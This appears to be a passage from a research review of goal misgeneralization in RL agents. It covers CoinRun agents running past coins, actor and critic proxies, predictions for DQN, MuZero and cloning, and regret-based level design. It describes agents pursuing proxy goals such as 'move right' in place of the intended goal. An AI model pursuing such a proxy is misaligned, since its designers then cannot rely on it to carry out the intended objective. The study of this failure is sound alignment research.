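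The V-MPO agents, however, collected coins in the first 80% of a level even though they had never seen one there during training. The PPO agents had seen coins in all parts of the level in at least a few training levels. The PPO experiment therefore tests how rare the corrective examples can be, while the V-MPO experiment tests how far their effect extends to new positions. Comparing the two algorithms would require running both under the same series of conditions.

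### The invisible coin

To allow for accidental successes, both teams estimated how often an agent hits the coin when it cannot see the coin. The results appear to differ on this estimate.

Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would still reach the coin's location. Even when trained with the coin always at the end of the level, their PPO agent reached the end without the coin less often than such a policy would. Shah and colleagues tested their trained V-MPO agents in levels with an invisible coin, and the agents scored nearly the same as they did with a visible one.

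At face value, the PPO agent was somewhat attracted to the coin and the V-MPO agent hardly at all. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent that cannot see the coin misses it and reaches the end in 60 of 100 levels, while the PPO agent does so in 50. Seeing the coin would then have changed the outcome in at least 10 levels. Perhaps the PPO agent jumped for coins close to its path and ignored the rest, which would mean it had a mixture of the intended goal and the proxy.

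The outcome could also have changed because the agent failed more often. Langosco and colleagues counted only episodes in which the agent both missed the coin and reached the end, so an agent that ignored the coin but then died or got stuck did not count. A coin in an unfamiliar place might have confused the agent, which would lower the count even if the coin did not attract it. Langosco and colleagues did measure deaths and stuck agents separately, but in the training levels, where the coin was usually in its normal place. Counting the coins collected in the test levels, with the coin visible and invisible, would separate the two explanations.

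Shah and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness. They reported average reward, which includes episodes in which the agent died. If a visible coin drew the agent off its usual path, it might collect a few more coins but also run into more enemies, so the average could stay the same even though the coin had affected the agent's behaviour.

Averaging over seeds could also hide an effect. If one of the ten agents collected 20 more coins per 100 levels when it could see them, and the other nine showed no difference, the average would rise by only 2. Even in a single agent, a weak attraction would be hard to detect, because a collection rate of about half over 1,000 episodes has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points.

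### What else differed

Even if the PPO agents really were more attracted to the coin, the update rule would be only one of many possible causes.

| | PPO experiment | V-MPO experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None | 256-unit LSTM |
| Network | Residual, based on the earlier IMPALA agent | Residual, with channels four times the usual number |
| Optimizer | Adam | RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
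| Agent tested | After 200 million steps | Best version from up to 500,000 updates |
| Training levels | 100,000 | 99,999,999 |
| Coin in test | Random reachable place | Random horizontal position, then dropped onto something solid |
| Main measure | Share of episodes that miss the coin and reach the end | Average reward |

An LSTM lets a network carry information from one time step to the next. The PPO agent saw one frame at a time, so once a coin had left the screen, the agent had no information that it had passed one. The V-MPO agent had an LSTM, so it could have remembered the coin and turned back. Memory evidently did not give it the intended goal, but it might have helped in other ways, such as tracking the agent's progress through the level.

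The wider network and the optimizer (the rule that sets the size of each change to the weights) could each affect which features the agent learns and how easily it tells the coin from the wall. The V-MPO experiment also had about 1,000 times as many training levels, which left less scope for memorizing individual levels.

Selecting the version with the highest training reward probably had different effects in different conditions. When the coin is always at the end, both goals earn the same reward, so this selects the most skilful version. Once the coin's position varies in training, selecting by reward favours versions that follow the coin. Shah and colleagues' selection may therefore have made the recovery look somewhat more complete than it would have been at the end of a typical run.

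The amount of training may also have differed greatly. Song and colleagues used batches of 128 sequences of 63 steps each in their Atari experiments. If Shah and colleagues kept this setting, 500,000 updates would use about 4 billion steps, 20 times as many as the PPO agents had. A longer run gives an agent more time to lose or gain a weak attraction to the coin.

Another likely difference is the discount factor, which was 0.999 in the PPO experiment. For Atari, Song and colleagues used 0.997 when an agent learned a single game and 0.99 when one agent learned them all. Shah and colleagues do not say which of these they used, though their LSTM matches that of the agent that learned all the games. A coin 100 steps away adds about 9 points to the return at 0.999, 7.4 at 0.997 and 3.7 at 0.99. A lower discount factor penalizes delay more, which could change how readily an agent leaves its path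 for a coin.

How each team placed the coin directly affects how often the agent reaches it by accident. A coin dropped onto the nearest solid surface may land in the agent's path more or less often than one put in any reachable place. A score of 5 out of 10 in one study therefore need not mean the same as 5 out of 10 in the other. Each study's baseline helps interpret its own scores but does not put both studies on a common scale.

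The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the apparent difference in their results to PPO or V-MPO. The similarity is more informative. Agents trained with the coin always at the end still ran past it, despite the combination of a different update rule, a network with memory and far more levels. The failure is therefore not peculiar to PPO or to one team's code. Individual changes may still have had an effect, since one might have strengthened the attraction to the coin while another weakened it.

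It is also unclear whether PPO and V-MPO learned exactly the same proxy. Langosco and colleagues' test with the passable wall supported "move right" as the PPO agents' proxy. Shah and colleagues described their V-MPO agents' goal as reaching the end of the level but did not report a similar test. Running the V-MPO agents in levels with a passable wall would be an easy way to find out.

### A third CoinRun result

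Stuart Armstrong and colleagues trained another standard agent for their 2023 paper *CoinRun*. They say they followed Langosco and colleagues, and they used the same number of levels (100,000) and steps (200 million). They never name the algorithm, but it was probably PPO. If so, the agent used the same algorithm as the original and adds nothing to the comparison with V-MPO.

Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. Their baseline, a simple hand-written policy that switches at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, collected it in 55.50% of levels. If both figures come from 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is more than 11 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

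Even a real gap does not show that the agent was attracted to the coin. The scripted policy doesn't try to avoid enemies or lava, so it should die more often and reach fewer coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap. But the policy also jumps regardless of what is in front of it, so it might touch coins that a trained agent would run beneath. Its accidental success rate could be higher or lower than the trained agent's, and the only way to measure the trained agent's rate is to hide the coin from it.

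The agent's behaviour in two levels supports their explanation. In one, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it. In the other, it got stuck at the left and never approached a group of monsters near the coin. An agent that the same researchers had retrained with a method called concept extrapolation went straight to the coin in that level. The first level is good evidence that the original agent learned the wrong goal, but the second is weaker evidence because the agent did not get far enough to show that it would have run past the coin.

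This run also cannot show whether PPO agents miss fewer coins than agents that cannot see them. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the original study's, and that one of the original researchers confirmed the two teams had used different baselines. Their 3.63 points and the original agent's advantage over the invisible-coin baseline therefore measure different things.

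### Other kinds of learner

A literature search in October 2026 found no newer experiments on these testbeds that used a value-based method such as DQN, a model-based method, an evolutionary method or a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The search was not thorough, so such experiments may exist. The recent studies it found used PPO.

A paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues includes a new version of Keys and Chests. They found it difficult to define its proxy goal as a reward, so they recorded the average number of keys the agent was carrying. The levels that distinguish the goals have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. This measure does not depend on how the agent learned, so another researcher could apply it unchanged to an agent trained with DQN.

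The other, by Brown and Young, shows that a large experiment is feasible when the game is simple. They trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes, for 3 million steps per training stage, and tested each agent's choices on 276 pairs of objects. The 108 agents that trained without distracting objects chose fairly consistently. After fitting a score for each object to three-quarters of the pairs, the researchers could correctly predict, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often.

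They also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It represents the agent's preferences with a few variables and simulates how these change as the agent learns to earn more reward. The simulation uses policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO. DQN does not use policy gradients, so training DQN agents in the same mazes would show whether the model describes goal learning in general or mainly goal learning under methods like PPO.

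## Do the actor and the critic learn the same goal, and what does that predict for other algorithms?

Langosco and colleagues examined the actor and critic of a PPO agent separately and concluded that the two had learned different proxies for the intended goal. Algorithms such as DQN choose actions from learned values, so their agents might follow a proxy more like the PPO critic's than the actor's.

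### What the critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The result is easiest to interpret at the end of the level. An agent at the end wall is about to earn 10 points if the coin is beside it, and has nothing to earn there otherwise. A critic that relied on the coin would give the two cases very different values, but this one did not. Halfway through a level, the correct value depends on how likely the agent is to bump into the coin, so the critic's lack of response to the coin is harder to judge there.

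High values near the wall make sense in the training levels. Discounting explains only a little of the rise, because the discount factor was close to 1. The rest probably reflects a lower risk of dying, since an agent at the wall has already survived the enemies and obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out in these maps, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The maps did not reliably show whether an object raised or lowered the critic's output. Buzzsaws, for instance, sometimes seemed to raise it. They therefore used only the size of the response, and concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

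An earlier attempt to look inside the network gave less clear results. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about an early version of the study, used tools that Jacob Hilton and colleagues had developed to analyse a CoinRun agent. The coin appeared to raise the critic's value in ordinary levels, but generally not in altered levels where it was placed at random. The tools also sort the network's activity into features. One feature seemed to detect coins in ordinary levels, but in the altered levels coins appeared in several features, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The post calls these results "somewhat inconclusive".

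Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level and not the coin, but he saw several problems with the evidence from inside the network. One was that the model had been trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the screen. Some of the change in the critic's response could therefore have come from the graphics instead of the coin's position.

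The analysis had also used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to measure their effect on the value. Hilton noted that a coin feature might still have had an effect, but one too weak for the feature to be selected. If the effect really was weaker, the network might have been detecting the coin less strongly or giving less weight to a coin it had detected. He suspected a mixture of both. He also warned that the tools illustrate each feature with the images that activate it most, so coins can fill these images even if the feature gives them little weight.

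The comparison of 950 images uses the critic's output directly, so it avoids the problems with selecting and illustrating features. Langosco and colleagues adapted all their arcade games from Procgen, so the mismatch between versions may not affect their later results.

### The passable wall

In the 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco tracked the critic's value through one episode. It responded far more strongly to the approaching end wall than to the coin. They concluded at that stage that both the actor and the critic had come to favour the proxy over the coin.

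The actor and critic disagreed in the later test, where the agent could pass through the end wall and did so in all 114 cases. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and was lower once the agent had passed through. The researchers reasoned that if the actor had the same goal as the critic, the agent would have stayed at the wall or returned to it, but it kept moving right.

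There were no exceptions in 114 cases, so if the cases are independent, the true stopping rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. This figure applies to the agents the researchers tested, and they do not say how many training runs the cases came from.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor pursues "move right" while the critic favours "move to the wall", and that they have different inductive biases. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor learns from a critic that has learned a proxy. They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

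### Does the agent have two goals?

The agent's first pass through the wall is weak evidence against a wall-seeking actor. Walls in the training levels were solid, so a wall-seeking actor could push right to stay at the wall, and the same action would carry it through a wall that was not solid. The agent did not turn back afterwards, which is better evidence that it was not seeking the wall.

However, neither the actor nor the critic had any training experience beyond the wall. The critic's values may be lower there only because the images are unfamiliar, and the actor may have kept pushing right because that was nearly always the best action in training.

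Further training with a passable wall would probably make the actor and critic agree. PPO updates the actor based partly on how the critic's value changes after an action. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the critic gives a value of 9 at the wall and 4 just beyond it. Passing through earns no reward, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.999 × 4 − 9, or about −5, and PPO would make the actor less likely to pass through again. Training would also lower the critic's value for a wall with no coin, so the agent might not stay at the wall for long. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic disagree before any such correction.

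The network's design also limits the possible explanations. The actor and the critic share a convolutional network, so both receive the same image features, but they have different training targets. The actor ignored the wall even though information about it was available.

As jbkjr and Langosco pointed out in 2021, "move right" is a very simple rule for choosing actions. The critic could not have learned this rule because it does not choose actions. It predicts how likely the reward is and how soon it will come, and the end wall is a good cue for that. The actor could have learned to follow the coin, the wall or a direction, but the critic could learn only which situations precede a reward. Because different solutions were available to each, the two may have learned different ones even if both favour simple solutions equally. The experiment therefore does not establish that the actor and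 critic have different inductive biases.

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) make a related argument using Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the agent's right. They compare two levels that open with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds. Moving right is the best first action in both levels, but a PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, so the correct values differ. To predict these values, the critic has to recognize the individual level, for example by its background, while the actor can choose the right action without that information.

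They found support for this in the values that PPO agents predicted. The value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line during an episode, as if the agent were tracking how many steps remained, while the value predicted by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Since Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels, memorized backgrounds probably explain little of their critic's behaviour. Even without such memorization, the same reward requires the actor and the critic to learn different things.

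Saying that the critic has a goal is also a stretch, because the definitions of goal misgeneralization used here infer goals from behaviour, and the critic doesn't act. The high value it assigns at an empty wall is a wrong prediction, which would become something like a goal if an agent used it to choose actions.

### A prediction for value-based agents

DQN normally takes the action with the highest value. If its values peak beside the end wall, as the PPO critic's do, an agent that always moved towards the highest value would stop at the passable wall or return to it. This predicts that DQN agents trained on the same levels should stay at the wall more often than PPO agents.

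The weak point is the inference from the value of a position to the value of an action. If an agent in a training level is one step to the left of the coin and γ = 0.999, moving right is worth 10 points, waiting one step first is worth 9.99, and stepping left and coming back is worth 9.98. A DQN agent that had learned these values exactly and applied them at the wall in a test level would push right and pass through, just as the PPO agent did.

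But the gaps between these values are tiny, and small errors in a learned value could make waiting or turning left look best. PPO can turn an equally small advantage into a strong preference because it raises the probability of the better action over many updates. A DQN agent might therefore stop at the wall simply because its action values are too close together. If so, it should also hesitate on ordinary stretches of the level where nothing marks a goal.

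The prediction would be refuted if skilled DQN agents whose values peak at the wall still pass through it and keep running about as often as PPO agents do. DQN agents whose values peak elsewhere, or that rarely reach the wall, would not test the prediction.

Researchers could also check part of the argument without training a new agent. At each step, they could try every action in a copy of the game and take the one that leads to the state the PPO critic values most. If the resulting agent also kept running past the wall, a peak in learned values would predict behaviour poorly even when those values control the actions.

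### Planning, imitation and evolution

The predictions in this part are conjectures about how three other kinds of learner would behave after training with the coin always at the end.

MuZero learns a model that predicts future rewards, values and actions, and uses it to search through possible futures before acting. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) tested MuZero on the standard Procgen games with 50 simulations per search. In the CoinRun testbed, its model would have learned that walls are solid. At a wall it can pass through, the agent should push right, expecting to stay in place, and end up on the other side. It might then turn back if the wall is still within reach of its search and the model predicts a higher value there.

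The agent's response to a coin in the middle of a level would depend on which cue its reward predictor had learned. In training, the coin and the end wall both signal a reward, so the predictor could rely on either. If it relies on the coin, the agent should turn toward coins within its search range and may run past those further away. If the agent treats near and distant coins alike, this explanation is probably wrong.

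Extra training on images could make the coin easier for an agent to detect without making it a goal, so the agent might still run past it. When Anand and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct the screen, its internal state kept more detail, such as the positions of characters and enemies.

Behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, copies a demonstrator's actions and uses no reward. If the coin is always at the end, a demonstrator that seeks the coin and one that moves right may produce the same recordings, and the clone could not then learn from them which goal its demonstrator had. Moving right would still be a simple way to reproduce the recordings, so the clone would probably run through the passable wall. With no critic, it would have no learned value estimate that could make it turn back. A clone that reliably stopped at the wall would be evidence against this account.

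Evolution strategies select changes to a network's weights by the total return of whole episodes. They need no critic, so nothing in training directly rewards the network for predicting how close the end of the level is. They should favour moving right at least as strongly as PPO does, and the agent should keep running past the wall. But they might fail to learn CoinRun from pixels at all, which would leave the prediction untested.

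### What comparisons on the standard Procgen games can show

Several studies have compared learners on the standard Procgen games, but they measured only return. Standard CoinRun puts the coin at the end of every level in both training and testing, so an agent that follows the coin and an agent that moves right can earn the same score. In the standard maze, the cheese is in a random place during both training and testing, so "go to the corner" is never a good proxy. A higher test score in these games means that an agent copes better with unfamiliar levels, but we can infer almost nothing from it about which of two goals the agent would pursue if they conflicted.

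Raileanu and Fergus made the comparison closest to the actor-critic question. Their method, DAAC, updates the policy as PPO does but gives the policy and the value function separate networks. The policy network also learns to predict advantages, because earlier agents with fully separate networks had learned poorly. They trained DAAC for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game, with 10 seeds. On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC averaged 162.3 on test levels, compared with 152.2 for PPG, an earlier method that also partly separates the two functions. PPG scored higher on the training levels, with 144.5 to DAAC's 131.0.

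In a further experiment on four games, Raileanu and Fergus kept the networks separate but trained the policy network to predict values instead of advantages, and test scores fell. Training to predict values can evidently change which features the policy learns, so it might also change the policy's goal. Running DAAC in the CoinRun testbed would show whether the actor still moves right when value prediction no longer shapes its features.

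A variant called IDAAC scored slightly higher, at 163.7. It discourages the policy network from keeping information about which of two observations came earlier in an episode. In the CoinRun training levels, the end wall and the coin both appear late, so IDAAC might make the policy less sensitive to both. If this conjecture is right, a method that improves the score on standard levels could make an agent more likely to run past a coin.

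Anand and colleagues made the most careful comparison between a planner and a value-based learner. They built a Q-learning agent with MuZero's code, network design and replay strategy, and trained both agents on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames. They also tested a version of the Q-learning agent that learned a five-step model but did not plan with it. They scaled scores so that 0 is a reference minimum and 1 is a reference maximum. The table lists each agent's training score, then its test score.

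| Game | Q-learning | Q-learning with a model | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.64 |
| Maze | 0.26 / −0.41 | 0.30 / −0.39 | 0.58 / −0.25 |
| Heist | 0.14 / −0.17 | 0.14 / −0.17 | 0.13 / −0.17 |
| Average of 16 games | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.72 / 0.50 |

On average, learning a model accounted for much of MuZero's advantage, and planning with it added a little more. For goal testing, the scores in Maze and Heist matter most, because the corner maze and Keys and Chests are modified versions of these games. All three agents scored below the reference minimum in unfamiliar levels of these games. If an agent can't find the cheese in an ordinary new maze, we can't use the corner maze to tell whether it prefers the cheese or the corner. More training levels might help, since MuZero's average test score across the games rose from 0.07 with 10 training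 levels to 0.68 with an unlimited number, although the first score comes from only one seed and the second from two.

Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues (2022) found in *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation* that some popular techniques that improve DQN on Atari games do not help on Procgen. A researcher who wants to test a DQN agent's goal on Procgen therefore cannot assume that settings from Atari will make the agent skilled enough for the test.

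Offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded play, makes it easier to separate the effect of the learning algorithm from that of the data. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained six methods on the same million steps of play by expert PPO agents, from 200 levels of each game. Behavioural cloning did best on new levels, ahead of three value-based methods and two that used transformers. All six did worse than PPO agents that had learned by playing.

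The same design, applied to recordings from CoinRun levels that have the coin at the end, could show whether cloning and value-based learning acquire different goals from identical experience. PPO and DQN agents cannot provide this comparison because they collect their own data. But the recordings would contain only what the demonstrator did, and agents trained with most of the methods might play too poorly for the test to be informative. Mediratta and colleagues found that adding more varied levels improved scores on new levels, while adding more data did not.

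*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), a newer study, trained agents inside a learned model of each game, using a curriculum that selected the most informative situations. The agents outperformed offline reinforcement learning methods in all seven Procgen games tested. Behavioural cloning, which the study also tested, averaged 5.31 points in CoinRun and 2.1 in Heist.

Some of these scores may be close to what an agent can earn by chance. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that random play on unfamiliar levels averages 3.28 points in CoinRun and 3.15 in Heist. The two studies may have used different settings, so their figures are not directly comparable, but 2.1 points in Heist is no evidence that an agent can play the game, let alone that it has a particular goal.

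Keshari also found that an agent's score can depend heavily on how it turns its action probabilities into actions. A PPO agent normally samples, so an action with a probability of 0.4 happens 40% of the time. It can also act greedily, always taking the most probable action. The same PPO networks averaged 5.72 points in CoinRun when they sampled and 3.57 when they acted greedily. In Miner, another Procgen game, they averaged 5.93 when they sampled and 0.60 when they acted greedily, which was less than the 1.17 from random play. The agents had trained for only 8 million steps and were weaker than usual in CoinRun, so the effect may be smaller in fully trained agents whose action probabilities are less evenly spread.

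Differences in how agents choose actions complicate the prediction about the passable wall. DQN agents normally act greedily, while Keshari found that PPO agents sample their actions in most published Procgen code. A PPO agent and a DQN agent could therefore behave differently at the wall even if they had learned the same proxy. Testing the PPO agent with both greedy and sampled actions would show how much of the difference comes from how actions are chosen.

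## Does changing the training procedure change the goal, or only the evidence?

A researcher can also keep the update rule and network fixed and change only which levels the agent plays. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in the fullest comparison of training methods on these testbeds, using PPO and a memoryless convolutional network throughout. In the same mazes, agents trained with some methods went to the cheese and agents trained with others went to the corner. The methods may instil different preferences, or they may only give the agent different evidence about what earns reward.

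### Why ordinary training can leave the proxy in place

The study defines distinguishing levels formally. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and let V′(π; θ) be its expected return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes V′ there also maximizes V:

argmax V′(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ)

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes V′ falls more than C short of the best possible V. The definition is one-sided because training can discourage the proxy only on levels where pursuing it can reduce the intended reward.

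If walls cut off the corner of a maze, no policy can earn any proxy reward, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. Because the definition requires only "at least one" such policy, the level counts as distinguishing, even though an agent that tries to reach the corner may find the cheese on its way. The share of distinguishing levels is therefore only a rough measure of the evidence against the proxy.

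Standard training aims to maximize expected value, the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always goes to the corner earns the best possible return on the other 99% and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. If training can end with any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it can end with this one.

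Theorem 1 generalizes this and extends it to deployment. If a share β of deployment levels is C-distinguishing, the policy's average loss in deployment can exceed βC. With β = 0.95 and C = 0.8, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.76 in deployment.

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. A program called the adversary picks the distribution of levels on which the current policy has the most expected regret, and the policy is trained to minimize this worst-case regret. Against the corner-seeking policy, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The policy's regret could then be close to 1, far above a tolerance of 0.01.

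Theorem 2 states that every policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Because the policy can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level and has no regret. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could have picked, including the deployment distribution.

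Under Theorem 1, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias. Theorem 2 rules out any policy that loses more than ε in deployment, so the learner's preference among the remaining policies can do little harm.

The guarantee needs an adversary that can find distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them. An imperfect adversary weakens the bound in proportion to how far it falls short. The agent must also be able to see the whole level. If two levels look the same at first but require opposite moves, no policy can avoid regret in both, and the adversary may keep choosing them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning then stagnates, even if the agent could still improve in other levels, and proposes a refined objective to address this. The problem could arise in CoinRun, where the agent sees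 only part of the level at a time.

### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three gridworlds, each with a 13-by-13 maze that the agent sees in full.

| Gridworld | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Mostly non-distinguishing levels | Mostly distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
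| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed independently |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

A program puts a wall on each square with a probability of 25%, so a level may have several routes to the cheese or none. About 18% of the levels with the cheese in the corner are unsolvable, compared with about 7% of those with the cheese in a random place, so even a perfect agent could not reach the cheese in every level.

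Cheese on a Dish gives the clearest choice, because the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches either object. In Cheese in the Corner, an agent that visits the corner first can still go to the cheese, as long as it does so within 128 steps.

Keys and Chests fits the formal definitions less well. At most three chests can be opened in either kind of level, and the best order depends on the layout, because a short detour for a second key can be worthwhile if it speeds up the later chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that gathers all the keys first usually loses only a little time, so these levels are only approximately non-distinguishing.

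The researchers mixed the two kinds of level and varied the share of distinguishing ones from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

### How each method chooses levels

Domain randomization draws a new batch of levels from the mix for every round of PPO training. The study compares it with two forms of regret-based environment design.

Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In about two rounds out of three, it draws new levels from the mix and estimates the agent's regret on them without training. In the other rounds, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the buffer.

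ACCEL does the same but also edits levels. After each round of training, it makes 12 small changes to each level the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In the two cheese games, for example, they never moved the cheese. But once the mix had supplied a distinguishing level, ACCEL could fill the buffer with variations on it.

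Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. The "oracle" estimate uses a search algorithm to calculate the best possible return in each level. In Keys and Chests, this means checking 21,600 sequences of keys and chests. The "max-latest" estimate needs no such knowledge of the game. It subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return the agent has ever earned there.

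Suppose an agent always goes to the corner, and the cheese is 20 steps away in another direction. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is about 0.98, so the agent's oracle regret is also about 0.98. If the agent has never reached the cheese in that level, the max-latest estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, so it gives the adversary no signal to keep the level. A single accidental success would raise the estimate sharply. The max-latest estimate therefore works best when an agent with the wrong goal sometimes reaches the right one by chance.

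Every agent received the same amount of PPO training within a game: 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The regret-based methods also used extra play to estimate regret, which roughly doubled the time per run.

### What the agents learned

With domain randomization, agents misgeneralized unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In the original CoinRun experiment, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement, so the share PPO needs varies by game.

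The agents with low returns were still competent. They did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish more often, or carried more keys, in the training conditions where they earned less intended reward.

If each of the 256 parallel games starts a new level in every round, a domain randomization agent plays about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. At a 1% share, about 16,000 of those levels have the cheese in a random place. The agents in Cheese in the Corner still learned to go to the corner, because these levels made up too little of the average return to correct them.

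All the regret-based methods prevented the failure in Cheese in the Corner at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was the most successful, remaining robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that lowest share, a whole run in the cheese games drew only about 16 distinguishing levels from the mix. Since ACCEL's edits did not move the cheese, the agents must have learned from a small number of positions to follow it in general.

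The advantage came from the levels the adversary selected. In almost every condition, it chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the mix. The exception was Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimate, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. With only three chests in a level, an agent rarely earns a high return by chance, so the estimate misses much of the level's regret. ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have made matters worse by producing more of the levels that the estimate had ranked too high.

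The researchers took one maze and moved the cheese through 122 positions, testing the agent from the first of eight seeds for each training condition. Agents trained with better methods or larger shares of distinguishing levels found the cheese in more positions, but even some of the successful agents missed it in certain positions.

The choice of levels can damage an agent's skill instead of its goal. Another adversary selected the levels with the lowest return, regardless of how much return was possible. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of its buffer for most training mixes. The resulting agents performed poorly even on non-distinguishing levels, so their low test scores are weak evidence of which goal they had learned.

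Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish, with three seeds per condition, agents trained with a 0.1% share gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should bring an agent closer to the best possible average and so limit how much it can pursue the proxy. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization still achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

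### Equal evidence and unequal evidence

If the choice of training levels counts as part of the learning algorithm, the study shows that different algorithms can produce different goals, even with the same reward and the same underlying mix of levels. But it does not show that they would do so given the same experience. Regret-based methods train the agent on more levels where pursuing the proxy reduces reward, and this difference is enough to explain why it learns a different goal.

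The methods' training evidence is closest to equal when the mix contains no distinguishing levels. In the cheese games, the standard regret-based methods then had no levels to select or copy that could count against the proxy, and they failed to prevent misgeneralization. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese freely, it prevented the failure even when the mix contained none of these levels. Both cases used the same update rule, network and rule for selecting levels. The difference was whether the adversary could create distinguishing levels.

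A matched run would test this explanation more directly. Suppose the adversary starts from a 1% share of distinguishing levels and ends up choosing them 30% of the time. A researcher could save the exact sequence of levels and train a new agent on it with ordinary PPO. If that agent also learned to follow the cheese, the evidence in those levels would be enough to explain why the first agent did. If it did not, the interaction between the adversary and the first agent must have mattered, perhaps because the adversary chose levels to suit that agent's current mistakes. The study measured how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels but did not include a matched run.

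The study's additional experiments varied the edits, the length of training, where the cheese could appear, the adversary's objective and how the agent's input represents the dish. None varied PPO or the network design. The change to the dish's representation is the most relevant to inductive bias.

In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is nine grids, or channels, that mark the positions of different things. One channel marks the cheese, and six identical channels mark the dish. The researchers added the duplicates to bias the agent towards the dish, then varied how many there were. With a single dish channel, even domain randomization was somewhat robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. Extra channels made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before.

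A simplified network shows how duplication could have this effect. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero, and one training step raises the weight of every active input by 0.1. In training, the cheese and the dish are on the same square, so the reward never favours the dish, and the dish's six channels and the cheese's one are all active there. If the two objects are separated after one step, the unit responds to the dish with a strength of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 and to the cheese with a strength of 0.1.

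For agents trained with domain randomization, this experiment changed the goal without changing the reward, the update rule or the mix of levels. It is therefore better evidence about inductive bias than the main comparison, although it concerns the agent's input and not the learning algorithm. It also suggests that differences between algorithms would be easier to detect when distinguishing levels are rare or absent. The regret-based agents saw enough of these levels to overcome the bias towards the dish, and two update rules with different biases might look identical under the same conditions.

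A brief search of preprints found no later study that repeats the comparison, though one may exist. Repeating it with another update rule would need fairly little compute, since each run took 40 minutes to two hours on a single GPU.

### Learning from test levels without rewards

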